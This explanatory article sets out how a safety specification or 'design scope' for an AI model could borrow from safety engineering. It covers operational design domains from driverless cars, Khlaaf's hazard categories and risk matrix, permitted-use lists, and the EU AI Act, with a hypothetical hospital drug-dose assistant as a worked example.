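# Design scopes for comprehensively safe AI models: what a safety specification would have to cover

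## What it means to call an AI model safe within a stated scope

Engineers who build aircraft, medical devices and automated cars call a product safe only for certain uses under certain conditions. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design against specific airworthiness rules, and a car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unfit for city streets or snow. Developers have mostly released general-purpose AI models, which have no single intended use, without a comparable statement of limits. Some AI safety researchers want developers to write one, which they call a *design scope*. It would set limits on what a model is for, who may use it, what inputs it takes, what powers it has, and under what conditions it runs.

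These researchers hold that, within a narrow enough scope, engineers could look for every way the model might cause harm, reduce each risk, and argue openly that the remaining danger is acceptable. A model that met this standard would be *comprehensively safe*, meaning safe against every identified kind of harm to users, third parties and society within its scope. The whole document, from the conditions of use to the rules for what happens at the boundary of the scope, is called a *safety specification*. The idea comes from safety engineering, and part of the dispute over it is about words that AI researchers and safety engineers use differently.

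### Harm, hazard, risk and their neighbours

A household water heater illustrates the differences. Suppose it keeps its tank at 70 degrees Celsius, has not broken down in ten years, and delivers very hot water at every tap, as its maker intended and its owner wanted. Then a child turns on the bath tap and is burned.

The burn is the *harm*. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on software with machine-learned parts, counts death, injury, property damage and harm to the environment or society, as well as lesser harms such as stress and financial loss. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, here water at the tap hot enough to scald. A hazard is necessary for an accident but not sufficient, so this one could exist for ten years before anyone got hurt. *Risk* combines the severity of the harm with its probability, so the same tap poses a greater risk in a nursery than in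 a workshop. A *safety requirement* is a testable constraint that engineers add to reduce the risk, such as a limit of 45 degrees on water leaving the bath tap.

The heater was *reliable*, meaning that it consistently performed as specified. Engineers often express reliability as the average time between failures. The textbook chapter distinguishes reliability from safety with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises makes the tank safer even if the walls stay thin.

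The same reasoning applies to machine learning. Models make fewer mistakes when they are more accurate or more robust, meaning that small disturbances to an input do not change the output. Neither property limits the damage a mistake causes. The chapter therefore advises engineers to treat every model as an unreliable component and to build a safe system around it. It adds that accidents often happen even when every component works as specified, because the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw, an assumption about the surroundings is wrong, or somebody uses the system in a situation it was not specified for. This last cause is the clearest reason to state a scope.

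Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, explains that safety protects the surroundings from the system, whereas *security* protects the system from its surroundings, especially attackers. If the heater has an internet-connected thermostat, a stranger who could turn it up is a security threat, and that threat can lead to a hazard. This overlap has led to some confusion over terms. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use "red teaming" to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing, a safety technique.

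The remaining term is *alignment*. Under the definition that Khlaaf takes from the AI literature, designers must ensure that a system's goals and behaviour accord with human values throughout its operation. A water heater has no goals, but this one met the nearest equivalent, since it did what its maker and its owner wanted.

### Meeting intent and preventing harm

Khlaaf accuses AI developers of conflating system requirements and safety, two things that engineers keep separate. A system requirement expresses a function that satisfies people's intent or needs. Intent and needs are matters of human values, so the demand that a system align with human values is one kind of system requirement. Safety work looks for harms that would arise even if the system met its specification perfectly, as well as harms from failed attempts to meet it. A developer who shows that a model does what people intended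 has thus shown that it meets a requirement, but has not yet begun the safety work. Khlaaf argues that equating alignment with safety has allowed those who build AI systems to "abdicate safety".

Her example is an automated car with the system requirement that it move into the appropriate lane before a turn. Engineers might derive from this a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The system requirement describes what the passenger wants, while the safety requirement protects people outside the car and includes a number that a test can check. Refining the system requirement might never lead an engineer to the safety requirement, which comes from asking how a correct lane change might end in a collision.

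Khlaaf treats language models the same way. One hazard in her paper is that a model generates text with a bias that disproportionately harms or benefits particular groups. She rates its severity as "critical", because the results could include injury to several people or serious errors affecting many, and its likelihood as "occasional" (between one in a thousand and one in ten). She offers these ratings as an informal illustration, not as measurements, but they show that a safety engineer expects a condition, a severity and a probability, whereas a developer would usually say that the model tries to be fair.

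She also argues that alignment is neither sufficient for safety nor a part of it, although many AI researchers would find treating it as one part a natural compromise. She holds that even developers who include preventing harm among the values they aim for still need risk assessments and additional oversight, because complex systems with well-meant specifications keep producing harms that nobody had explored.

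Alignment researchers can reasonably reply that the definition Khlaaf quotes refers to human values, which are wider than the wishes of whoever commissioned the product, and that most people's values include a strong objection to scalding children. A system that fully shared those values would watch for harm to third parties without being told to. Also, not all research on advanced AI begins from intent. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for justifying the safety of advanced AI systems, has developers specify the unacceptable outcomes at an early step and then argue that the system will not cause them. One of its four categories of argument, inability, is that the system could not cause such an outcome in any realistic setting, whatever its aims. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) places system safety assessment in its chapter on risk and the definition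 of a system's purpose in its chapter on development, which is roughly the separation Khlaaf asks for. Both documents are later than her paper, so they may show that the field has changed since 2023 rather than that she misread it.

The reply refutes the idea that alignment research is not concerned with harm. It is a weaker answer to Khlaaf's practical point, because a system can have good values without knowing the circumstances. A heater built to avoid harming anyone would still need a way to detect that a child was in the bath. A language model with perfect values can still give a wrong answer from an outdated document, or a correct answer to someone who will misread it.

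Test results showing that a model follows instructions, or refuses the requests its developer disapproves of, are evidence that it meets requirements. To claim that the model is safe, the developer has to list the hazards, including those of the intended use, estimate the risk from each, and set a constraint that reduces that risk. The list has to include hazards to people who never chose to use the product. If the intended function itself causes the harm, as with the heater, training or tuning the system to perform that function more faithfully will not help, and somebody has to change the specification.

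### Ellen's call for a design scope

The phrase "design scope" for a "comprehensively safe model" comes from Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, where small teams spend about three months on a research project. After the 2024 camp, Ellen published a call for new proposals, including engineering projects to define such a scope. By safety he means constraining a system's potential for harm.

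His first premise is that safety depends on context. Harm results from a system's interactions with a surrounding world that is more complex than the system, so examining the system alone cannot settle whether it is safe. This view is standard in safety engineering. The textbook chapter *Safety* even states that software by itself cannot be unsafe, and that problems arise when software moves something in the world or when people act on its output. Khlaaf applies this to general-purpose models, arguing that without stated conditions of use, they have too many possible applications, and so too many risks, to assess. She proposes borrowing a concept from automated driving, the *operational design domain* (ODD), which describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly, and adapting its categories to AI.

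The second premise is that safety must be comprehensive. Ellen describes safety engineering as protecting users first and, from there, society and the ecosystem at large. He argues that if a company cannot design an AI product that avoids harming its present users, nobody has sound reason to believe that a much larger version of the design will spare future generations. This is reasonable, since failure at an easier task is evidence about a harder one. But evidence that a product is safe for its users doesn't settle whether it is safe for society. A product can satisfy each user and still do damage because so many people use it, as a social media feed may do. This is a better reason to require comprehensive safety than the one Ellen gives.

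Because safety depends on context, a specification has to cover a range of uses narrow enough for engineers to examine. Within that range, they have to consider a wide variety of harms, since safety must also be comprehensive. Much present work instead takes a model with almost unlimited uses and tests it for a short list of severe harms.

Ellen wants AI restricted. He coordinated the camp's projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI development, and Linda Linsefors, who ran the 2024 camp with him, sent applicants with such proposals to him. In his call for projects, he accused companies of releasing "unscoped designs" and asked for work that would help restrict AI, including demonstrations that present models are already unsafe. He also believes that nobody could keep machinery safe once it reprograms and reproduces itself, which is a much stronger claim than either premise. For Ellen, a design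 scope is partly a standard that today's products fail. But someone who wants AI development to continue can accept both premises, and Khlaaf made a similar demand for stated limits in a paper meant to help developers and auditors assess AI systems for deployment.

### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

Ellen's example of work on a design scope was a 2024 camp project, led by Igor Krawczuk, on realistic operational design domains for products built on foundation models. A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that other companies build into their own products. These companies typically send the model inputs and receive outputs over a network, often with little insight into how it works. They therefore may not know what the model will do, and its developer may not know what the final product is for.

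*AISC 2024* (2023), Pochinkov's summary of the camp's proposals, describes the contrast at the centre of Krawczuk's plan. Pochinkov, another project lead, warns that the summary loses detail. Current methods for aligning language models resemble "blacklisting", or using a *forbidden list*, in which developers identify bad behaviours and train or filter them out, and any use not on the list is allowed. An operational design domain resembles "whitelisting", or using a *permitted list*, in which designers state what the system may do and allow nothing else.

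If a list of forbidden uses omits a dangerous one, the model goes ahead, and the omission may come to light through an accident. When a list of permitted uses omits a harmless one, the model turns away a user, who can complain and have the list extended. Permitted lists therefore prevent some harm but inconvenience some users. They also make hazard analysis more manageable, because engineers can work through twenty named uses but not everything people might type.

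Listing a use as permitted does not make it safe. Any list for the water heater, for example, would include filling a bath. If a system accepts ordinary language, something also has to decide whether each request falls under a permitted use, and that decision can be wrong. Another objection is commercial, since much of the appeal of a general-purpose model lies in uses nobody thought to list. Krawczuk recognised this in the proposal and set out to show that the approach was economical as well as feasible and effective.

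The proposal sought four to six people and divided the work among them:

- A specification researcher would draft guidelines and publish them with a request for comments. The role called for experience in safety settings.
- Another member would search for use cases and work out how to "slice" the operational design domain, that is, how to cut a general-purpose model's possible uses into pieces small enough to specify.
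- A third would study user access, including levels of access and "know your customer" checks, the identity checks that banks carry out on their clients. A permitted use may be safe only in the hands of certain people.
- One or more members would review recent literature on high-assurance methods for machine learning.
- The last would build a proof of concept on top of existing models, which required knowledge of OpenAI and of the programming interfaces through which products call a model.

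The camp finished with 159 participants, and Linsefors called it a success. Krawczuk's team of five has a software repository but appears to have published no specification, paper or evaluation. Within this project, the claim that permitted lists would be feasible, economical and effective for products built on foundation models is therefore still a proposal.

A list of permitted uses could be very short. For example, a hypothetical ward assistant is a general-purpose model that answers nurses' drug-dose questions on one hospital's adult wards, using the hospital's drug list and the open patient record. It cannot prescribe, order or edit records.

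### Why "safe in full" cannot mean zero risk

Even a scope as narrow as the ward assistant's would leave some risk, partly because measures against one harm can increase another or introduce new ways to fail. The water heater's owner could turn the thermostat down until no tap can scald, but *Legionella* bacteria, which cause a severe pneumonia, can multiply in a lukewarm tank. Keeping the tank hot and fitting a valve that mixes in cold water at the tap addresses both hazards, but the valve can jam. An assessment that covers only a few chosen harms can mislead because it may miss those that a safety measure increases or introduces.

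According to the textbook chapter, nobody can fully guarantee the safety of a nontrivial system. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software has a certain property, but the proof may depend on a wrong assumption about the software's environment, or the requirements may be incomplete. No method of hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. Engineers therefore aim to demonstrate an acceptably low level of risk. The chapter's example is a delivery robot that uses the pavement, which people might accept as safe enough if its accidents are rare and much less frequent than those human operators cause.

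Khlaaf likewise works with *tolerable risk*, the risk that an assessment allows for a given hazard, and asks developers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. She warns that this is harder for AI than for older technology. Hardware makers can measure how often a part fails at random, but a machine-learned model fails in new and irregular ways that are hard to measure this way, and its design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A tolerable-risk figure is of limited use if nobody can estimate the actual risk to compare with it.

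"Comprehensive" therefore has to describe breadth. A model is comprehensively safe if somebody has looked for every kind of harm within the scope, set a tolerable level for each hazard found, and given reasons to believe that the model stays below it. The claim can still be wrong if everyone missed a hazard. It also depends on who sets the levels and under what pressure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that appeals to national security in the United States are allowing faster adoption of AI by lowering safety and security thresholds, and that this may leave the country weaker against its adversaries. For the ward assistant, the hospital would have to state how many wrong doses it will tolerate and how severe they can be, and defend those limits to patients, who bear the risk but never use the product.

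## The operating envelope: stating where and for what a model may be used

A hospital cannot set a tolerable number of wrong doses until it has decided which questions the ward assistant may answer, who may ask them, and about which patients. Those decisions make up the *operating envelope*, the part of a safety specification that states the conditions of use engineers designed the system for. Makers of automated cars already submit such limits to regulators as an operational design domain (ODD), a concept Khlaaf wants to adapt for AI.

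### Road, speed and weather

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". This is the usual definition, and it comes from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, repeats it. The conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Because the definition applies to single features, one car may have separate ODDs for motorway driving and parking.

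The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) set a narrow operating envelope when it allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer a system called DRIVE PILOT. The system may drive only on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excludes city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. A later list from the California DMV (2026) keeps the speed and daylight limits, names the regions and interstate highways, and adds heavy smoke, heavy dust and snowstorms to the exclusions.

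Waymo, whose cars carry passengers without a driver, has a much wider envelope. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at all speed limits, by day and night, in rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice buildup on the road, and it limits the cars to the area shown on its map. The company can set tighter limits from day to day for some or all of its cars, for example at certain hours or in certain weather, without changing the limits approved by the regulator.

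Even these documents contain vague limits. "Widespread" snow is a matter of judgement, and the 2023 Mercedes permit excludes any weather found to affect the system's performance, which is nearly circular because it defines the conditions for use by how well the system performs in them. Engineers can fix such wording by substituting a measurement, such as visibility in metres.

Regulators elsewhere are asking for similar descriptions. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft United Nations rules, lists geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. UN News (2026) reported that the rules, adopted in June 2026, also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles continuously after release. An envelope depends partly on assumptions about the world, and monitoring can reveal that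 an assumption was wrong.

ISO's *Road Vehicles*, the international standard for describing operational design domains (ODDs), calls the ODD of a level 5 system, the highest level of driving automation, unlimited because such a car could operate everywhere. The standard mainly concerns levels 3 and 4, where limits remain. A developer who releases a general-purpose model without stating an operating envelope implicitly makes the same kind of claim as a carmaker who claims level 5, but without realizing it.

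### Detecting the boundary and falling back

Limits on the conditions in which a vehicle may operate protect people only if the vehicle stays within them. Guidance from the University of York therefore asks manufacturers to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A manufacturer that cannot show this may have to restrict the conditions further, and one that wants to widen them has to produce more evidence.

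A car can easily check some limits, by comparing its position with a map or reading its own speed. It has to infer others, such as ice on the road, from sensors that may work badly in the weather they have to detect. Good design also leaves a margin before the boundary. Waymo's cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, long before conditions would require them to stop.

At the boundary, DRIVE PILOT prompts the driver to take over, which only works if the driver is ready. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules require the system to verify the driver's readiness before it transfers control, and to bring the vehicle to a safe and controlled state if nobody responds. Waymo's driverless cars have no driver to take over, so the company designs them to reach a *minimal risk condition* by themselves. This is the industry's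 term for a stable state, usually a stop, in which a crash is less likely.

A stop is rarely free of risk, since a stationary car on a fast road is a hazard. The equivalent for a language model is declining to answer, which can also be risky even though it looks harmless. The nurse still has a patient who needs a drug, and she may guess if the assistant offers no alternative. The operating envelope therefore has to include a fallback she can use at three in the morning, just as a carmaker has to find somewhere for the car to stop.

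### Aircraft types and medical devices

Aviation ties its limits to a particular design. Khlaaf points out that regulators have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle, and concludes that a general-purpose model can be assessed for one task without first working out how to evaluate it for every conceivable task. An aircraft's type certificate includes operating limitations, such as maximum weights and speeds, and American rules forbid pilots to fly outside the limitations in the approved flight manual. Anyone who makes a major change to the design needs further approval.

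Medical device law starts from what the manufacturer says a device is for. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's *intended purpose* as the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. American law has a similar concept, intended use. If two companies sold the same pulse sensor, one to count heartbeats during exercise and the other to detect a dangerous heart rhythm, only the second would have to show that the sensor detects the rhythm reliably. Because advertising counts too, a company cannot state a narrow purpose in the manual and promise more in its brochures.

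These fields rely on different people or machines to respect the limits. A driverless car's software has to detect the boundary. Pilots are licensed, trained and legally required to stay within the flight manual's limits. Clinicians read the label, although in many countries doctors may use their professional judgement to depart from it. The California DMV made drivers partly responsible too, since Mercedes owners have to watch a video about the system's capabilities before the company will activate it.

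A public chatbot has millions of users with no licence and little reason to read its instructions. Its envelope therefore cannot depend on users to observe its limits, as an aircraft's depends on the pilot. The ward assistant's envelope can depend more on its users, because they are professionals whom the hospital can train and identify.

### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf proposes five categories for AI systems because road type and weather do not help describe a chatbot. Each category has a sample list that organisations can extend.

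*Application or domain* connects each risk to the setting where it could hurt someone. Her sample list has 17 entries, including human health, law, finance, journalism and defence. If a model confuses two similar names, a marketing department may send a letter to the wrong customer, whereas a hospital ward may give a patient the wrong drug.

*Users and agents* covers the person typing, the people the model makes judgements about, those whose data trained it, the owners of the data and the model, and the workers who label training examples. It also covers what any "human in the loop", a person placed somewhere in the process, is there to do. Khlaaf complains that developers use such people to shift accountability, or to claim that a system shares human values, without specifying their role. She borrows nine possible roles from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson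 Price, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and taking responsibility. If the hospital expects its nurses to catch the assistant's mistakes, they need the time and training to do so, or they will be there mainly to take the blame.

A *vector* is a route by which harm can enter a system or spread from it. Vectors include sensors, training data, the model and its source code, the user interface, and later maintenance. For the ward assistant, the patient record is one vector. If the record contains the patient's weight from last year, a model that reads it correctly can still produce the wrong dose.

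*Protected characteristics* include age, race, disability, pregnancy and language. Khlaaf puts them in a separate category because most harms researchers have identified in machine-learned systems fall disproportionately on protected groups. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups, so it is more likely to miss cancers on non-white skin, a problem that could go unnoticed if only overall accuracy is reported.

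*Assets* are the things an organisation could lose, such as data, computing power, tools, money and equipment. This category brings security into the assessment, since the theft of patient records harms people even if every dose is right. It also covers staff, as in Khlaaf's example of a data labeller who suffers lasting mental distress from working through hateful material.

She wants a separate assessment for each intended use because applications can share a risk but differ in its source and consequences. A team could also get through an assessment of this size. Her sample lists of applications, users and protected characteristics, with the human in the loop counted once, give 2,584 combinations, but only 152 for a single application. However, a company with fifty products needs fifty assessments. Some evidence might carry over, such as how often a model misreads a table, but the assessors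 would still have to work out the effect of a misread table in each setting.

As an envelope, though, the taxonomy is incomplete. An entry in a car's ODD sets a limit, such as 40 miles per hour. Application, users and some vectors can also serve as limits, but "race" and "computing power" don't limit where a model may operate. Assessors can use them to identify people and things that could come to harm, and Khlaaf mainly uses the categories this way, as columns in a table of hazards. None of the five categories specifies what the system should do at the boundary, which is essential under the driving standards.

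Khlaaf posted her report to the preprint server arXiv in June 2026, but its title page is still dated 7 March 2023 and the five categories are unchanged. Its remark that nobody had extended ODDs beyond vehicles is therefore out of date. Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) that Europe's aviation safety agency now applies the concept to any AI-based system in its field, and that other industries are following. Most of these systems have a narrow function. Applying the concept to general-purpose models, as Khlaaf recommends, is still largely a proposal.

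### An envelope for the ward assistant

The hospital could begin with limits like these, which are invented for illustration.

| Part of the envelope | Limit |
|---|---|
| Permitted questions | Dose, route, timing and daily maximum of a drug that a doctor has already prescribed for the patient whose record is open |
| Users | Registered nurses on shift on an adult ward, logged in under their own names |
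| Inputs | A typed question in English; the current hospital drug list; the open patient record, with a recent weight and kidney test |
| Tools | Read-only access to the drug list and the open record; no prescribing, ordering, editing or web search |
| Setting | One hospital's adult wards, on hospital computers, with the drug list and record system both working |
| Exclusions | Patients under 18; pregnant patients; cancer chemotherapy; drugs not on the list; diagnosis; choice of drug |
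| Fallback | Give no dose, show which limit applies, open the drug-list entry if there is one, and give the duty pharmacist's number |

Ordinary software can check most of this. A login identifies the nurse, the record gives the patient's age, and access permissions can prevent a program from editing records. Other limits depend on hospital routine. The assistant can exclude pregnant patients only if somebody has recorded the pregnancy, and the fallback is safe only if a pharmacist answers the phone.

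Several rows also limit harm from errors the assistant cannot detect. For example, it cannot tell when a nurse is standing at bed four with the record for bed three open. Restricting it to drugs a doctor has already prescribed for the patient in the record catches some of these mix-ups, because the two patients often have different prescriptions.

### Deriving the boundary from records

The table lists limits one at a time, but they interact. Christensen and colleagues call the parameters and their ranges the *taxonomy* of an ODD, and the ways the parameters constrain one another its *ontology*. A car's tightest turn depends on its speed. On the ward, a dose that suits a patient's weight may be too high for their kidneys. Experts can often state the ranges but find the interactions much harder to write down in advance.

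The group's method, first published in January 2026 and since revised, tries to recover both from data. It takes records of conditions in which a system has operated, each a list of numbers such as altitude and speed. Engineers label the records that belong inside the ODD and can add others that lie outside it. They also document how finely the instruments recorded each number, the highest score a known outside point may receive, and the share of valid conditions they will accept excluding by mistake. The software then draws the boundary.

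1. It sets aside some of the inside records for a later check and merges near-duplicates among the rest, so that a condition the system met a thousand times counts no more than one it met once.
2. It centres a bell-shaped curve on each remaining record. For a single parameter, the score that record *i* gives to a condition x is αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²). This equals 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance.
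3. It sets the width σᵢ from the distance to the nearest other record. Records with close neighbours get wide curves that bridge the gaps between them, while isolated records get narrow ones. With 1,000 records, the widest curve is about 2.6 times the typical gap.
4. It combines the scores as α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − αₙ(x)). Two records that each give a condition 0.5 together give it 0.75, and the total can never exceed 1.
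5. It checks the known outside points. If one scores too high, the software narrows the curve that contributes most and repeats this until every outside point is below the permitted score.
6. It uses the records it set aside to choose a threshold. A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches the threshold. If the engineers accept 10 per cent wrongful exclusions, a new valid condition has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below it, provided that new conditions resemble the recorded ones.

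Christensen and colleagues first tried the method on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew, including a ring, a banana shape and two separate blobs. They compared it with the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would make around all the points. A hull fills in holes and gaps, which is dangerous if a gap represents a combination of speed and altitude that no aircraft can safely fly. One measure divides the area shared by the estimated and true regions by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. The new method scored 0.855 on the two blobs and 0.775 on the banana, compared with 0.488 and 0.338 for the hull. On the ring the two methods scored almost the same, but the hull's errors lay in the hole, while the new method's formed a thin layer along the edge.

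The hull is a weak baseline. Established statistical methods ranked points as inside or outside about as well as the researchers' method did, and the researchers' case for their method rests more on its predictability. The same records always produce the same boundary, regardless of the order in which they arrive, which a certifying authority is likely to value.

They then applied the method to preliminary neural-network versions of a next-generation warning system for aircraft collision avoidance, one advising on vertical manoeuvres and the other on horizontal ones. They built the envelopes from 622,110 and 385,925 records respectively, and tested each on a million conditions already known to be inside or outside. More than 99 per cent of the conditions that the method accepted were truly inside. But at the threshold calibrated for 10 per cent wrongful exclusions, it accepted only 59 per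 cent of the valid vertical conditions and 46 per cent of the horizontal ones. The 10 per cent rate did not apply to these tests because the test conditions covered the whole domain, including large parts that were absent from the records.

This is the safer way to err, and it resembles a permitted list that excludes harmless requests. In another test, the team removed a region from the vertical system's domain. The hull wrongly accepted 55 per cent of new points from that region, while the method accepted 4 per cent. Giving the method examples of points outside the domain reduced its figure to about half a per cent.

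However, the boundary shows where data are dense, which the researchers distinguish from where operation is safe. If the records labelled as inside the boundary include an unsafe condition, the boundary will include it too. The researchers have not tested the effects of mislabelled records or of changes in conditions between development and use. They present the result as one piece of evidence to consider alongside expert judgement. Similarly, a hospital that recorded nurses' questions for a year would learn what nurses ask, including questions about any unsafe shortcuts that had become routine.

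### Requests without agreed axes

Applying this method to language would first require turning each question into numbers. Software can do this by converting sentences into long lists of numbers that are close together when the sentences have similar meanings. But similarity in meaning is a poor guide to similarity in risk. "Can I give 15 milligrams?" and "Can I give 50 milligrams?" are nearly the same sentence, and so are two questions that differ only in the word "adult" or "child".

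The number of dimensions is another obstacle. Christensen and colleagues report that even five dimensions caused trouble when data were sparse. At a fixed threshold, their default setting produced a region that overlapped with the true one by at most 0.029, compared with 0.591 for a narrower setting. Numerical representations of sentences typically have hundreds of dimensions or more, with no agreed meaning for each. A regulator can ask Waymo for a speed range but has no comparable unit for how far a question is from being about doses.

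Unlike fog, which doesn't respond to a carmaker's limits, users can reword a request that fails. Suppose a nurse asks for a paediatric dose for a colleague's child and gets no answer. She might then ask about "an adult who weighs 18 kilograms". She may mean no harm, and every word of her question fits the permitted list. The hospital can prevent this by requiring that weights come only from the open record, not from the question. Software can check that rule without judging what the question means. The same approach works wherever the dangerous part of a request is a number or a name, but often it is neither.

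A permitted task can also contain a forbidden one. The assistant is allowed to give the dose of an antibiotic that the kidneys clear, but it may first have to decide whether two conflicting kidney tests show that the patient is getting worse, which is close to diagnosis. A nurse who asks how to convert a dose of one opioid into another may actually want to know whether to switch. The problem is larger outside the hospital, where an assistant permitted to translate can translate instructions for a crime, and one permitted to write programs is in effect permitted to do anything a program can do. Naming a task therefore does little to limit it unless the specification also restricts the material the assistant works on and what happens to the result.

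These difficulties affect some envelopes much more than others. If nurses could only question the ward assistant through a menu of drugs and routes, most of the difficulties would disappear, but so would much of the reason for using a language model. The more freedom the hospital gives nurses beyond that menu, the more requests somebody has to classify. A later section describes how to classify them.

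### Purpose and misuse in the EU AI Act

European law has a version of the envelope stated in words rather than measurements. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system's *intended purpose* much as medical device law does. It is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name.

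The Act also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It doesn't require bad intent. A tired nurse who asks about the wrong patient is misusing the ward assistant in this sense, as is a doctor who borrows her login. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, its risk-management rules, once they apply, will require providers to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. This is better than defining an envelope and blaming the user for everything outside it.

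The two definitions work together when a system has one purpose. Engineers then know who will use it, where and for what, so they can ask how tired, hurried or curious people in that place are likely to depart from the intended use. A list of those departures for an adult ward might have thirty entries, and people who work there could check it.

The definitions give much less guidance for a general-purpose model, which the Act describes as able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. If the provider states an equally wide purpose, such as assisting people with their work, almost no use departs from it, so almost nothing counts as foreseeable misuse. If the provider states a narrow purpose but sells a model that can do far more, so many other uses become foreseeable that the possible misuses are too numerous to assess.

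The Act deals with this partly by giving providers of general-purpose models a separate set of duties. They must document the tasks they intend a model to perform, the kinds of system into which others can build it, and their acceptable-use policies. A company or hospital that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties for the resulting system. This could apply to a hospital that turned a general chatbot into a dosing assistant, depending on how medical device law classified the product. The hospital would then have to define the intended purpose and anticipate misuse itself, for a model whose training it did not control and may know little about.

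## Hazards and requirements: what the specification must rule out

A nurse can stay within every limit in the ward assistant's envelope and still give a patient too much of a drug. The hospital therefore has to work out what could go wrong during permitted use and predictable misuse, and write a constraint against each possibility. Safety engineers usually go about this in six steps:

1. They list the *losses*, meaning outcomes that the people affected consider unacceptable, such as a patient's death.
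2. They look for hazards, the conditions that could lead to a loss while the system is in use.
3. They rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be and how often it is likely to occur.
4. They compare the rating with the tolerable risk.
5. If the risk is too high, they add a safety requirement.
6. They rate the hazard again with the requirement in place, and check whether the requirement has created new hazards.

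Khlaaf wants assessors to repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains.

### The risk matrix

Many engineers record their ratings in a *risk matrix*, a grid of severity against frequency. Khlaaf adapts the one in MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. Severity runs from 1 (worst) to 4 and frequency from A (most frequent) to E, so each hazard gets a code such as 2B. The standard covers all kinds of military equipment, and assessors must also consider hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for defence procurement staff.

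Khlaaf keeps the codes but rewrites the severity categories for AI. Her "critical" category includes manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm, as well as errors with serious consequences for many people. The rules for acting on each code come from *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of an OpenAI model that writes computer programs.

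| Frequency | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Review |
| B Probable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Review |
| C Occasional | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| D Remote | Undesirable | Undesirable | Review | Acceptable |
| E Improbable | Review | Review | Review | Acceptable |

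If a risk is rated "unacceptable", the operator must stop and fix the problem immediately. If it is rated "undesirable", senior managers decide whether to accept it. If it is rated "review", it is acceptable once management has looked at it.

Khlaaf's published example is a skin cancer classifier that misses more cancers on non-white skin. She rates the hazard 2B, critical and probable, so under the 2022 rules a clinic would have to stop using the classifier. Her entry leaves the mitigation and the rating after mitigation blank. A clinic might require the classifier to detect at least 95 per cent of cancers in every skin-tone group, and send patients to a dermatologist if their group has too few test images to check. If this made missed cancers only occasional, the rating would fall to 2C, which senior managers could accept.

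The severity rating is debatable, however, because a missed skin cancer can kill, and death belongs in category 1. The choice of category makes no difference before the fix, when 1B and 2B are both unacceptable, but it decides the outcome afterward, because 1C is still unacceptable and 2C is not. A clinic that wants to keep the classifier has a motive to choose the milder category, so its specification should include the reasons for each rating.

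Frequency ratings can also mislead because they depend on what the assessor counts. Suppose nurses ask the ward assistant 500 questions a day, and one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose. Most people would call that rate remote, but would call the resulting 18 or so dangerous answers a year frequent. If such a dose could kill, the same assistant would get a rating of 1D when the assessor counts per answer and 1A when the assessor counts per year. The hospital should count dangerous answers per year, because the number of patients at risk depends on the total.

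### How much a safeguard has to catch

Once the hospital has set a tolerable risk, it can work out how reliable a safeguard must be. If it will tolerate one dangerous dose on a nurse's screen every ten years, and expects 18 a year without protection, the safeguard may miss no more than about one in 180. Engineers express such targets as *safety integrity levels*, which Khlaaf defines by the probability that a safety function fails when it is needed. IEC 61508, a widely used international standard, has four levels, and each allows roughly a tenth as many failures as the one below.

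The calculation assumes that the safeguard fails independently of the model. If the patient's record contains the wrong weight, the model and a program that checks its answers will both go wrong, and the true figure will be worse than one in 180.

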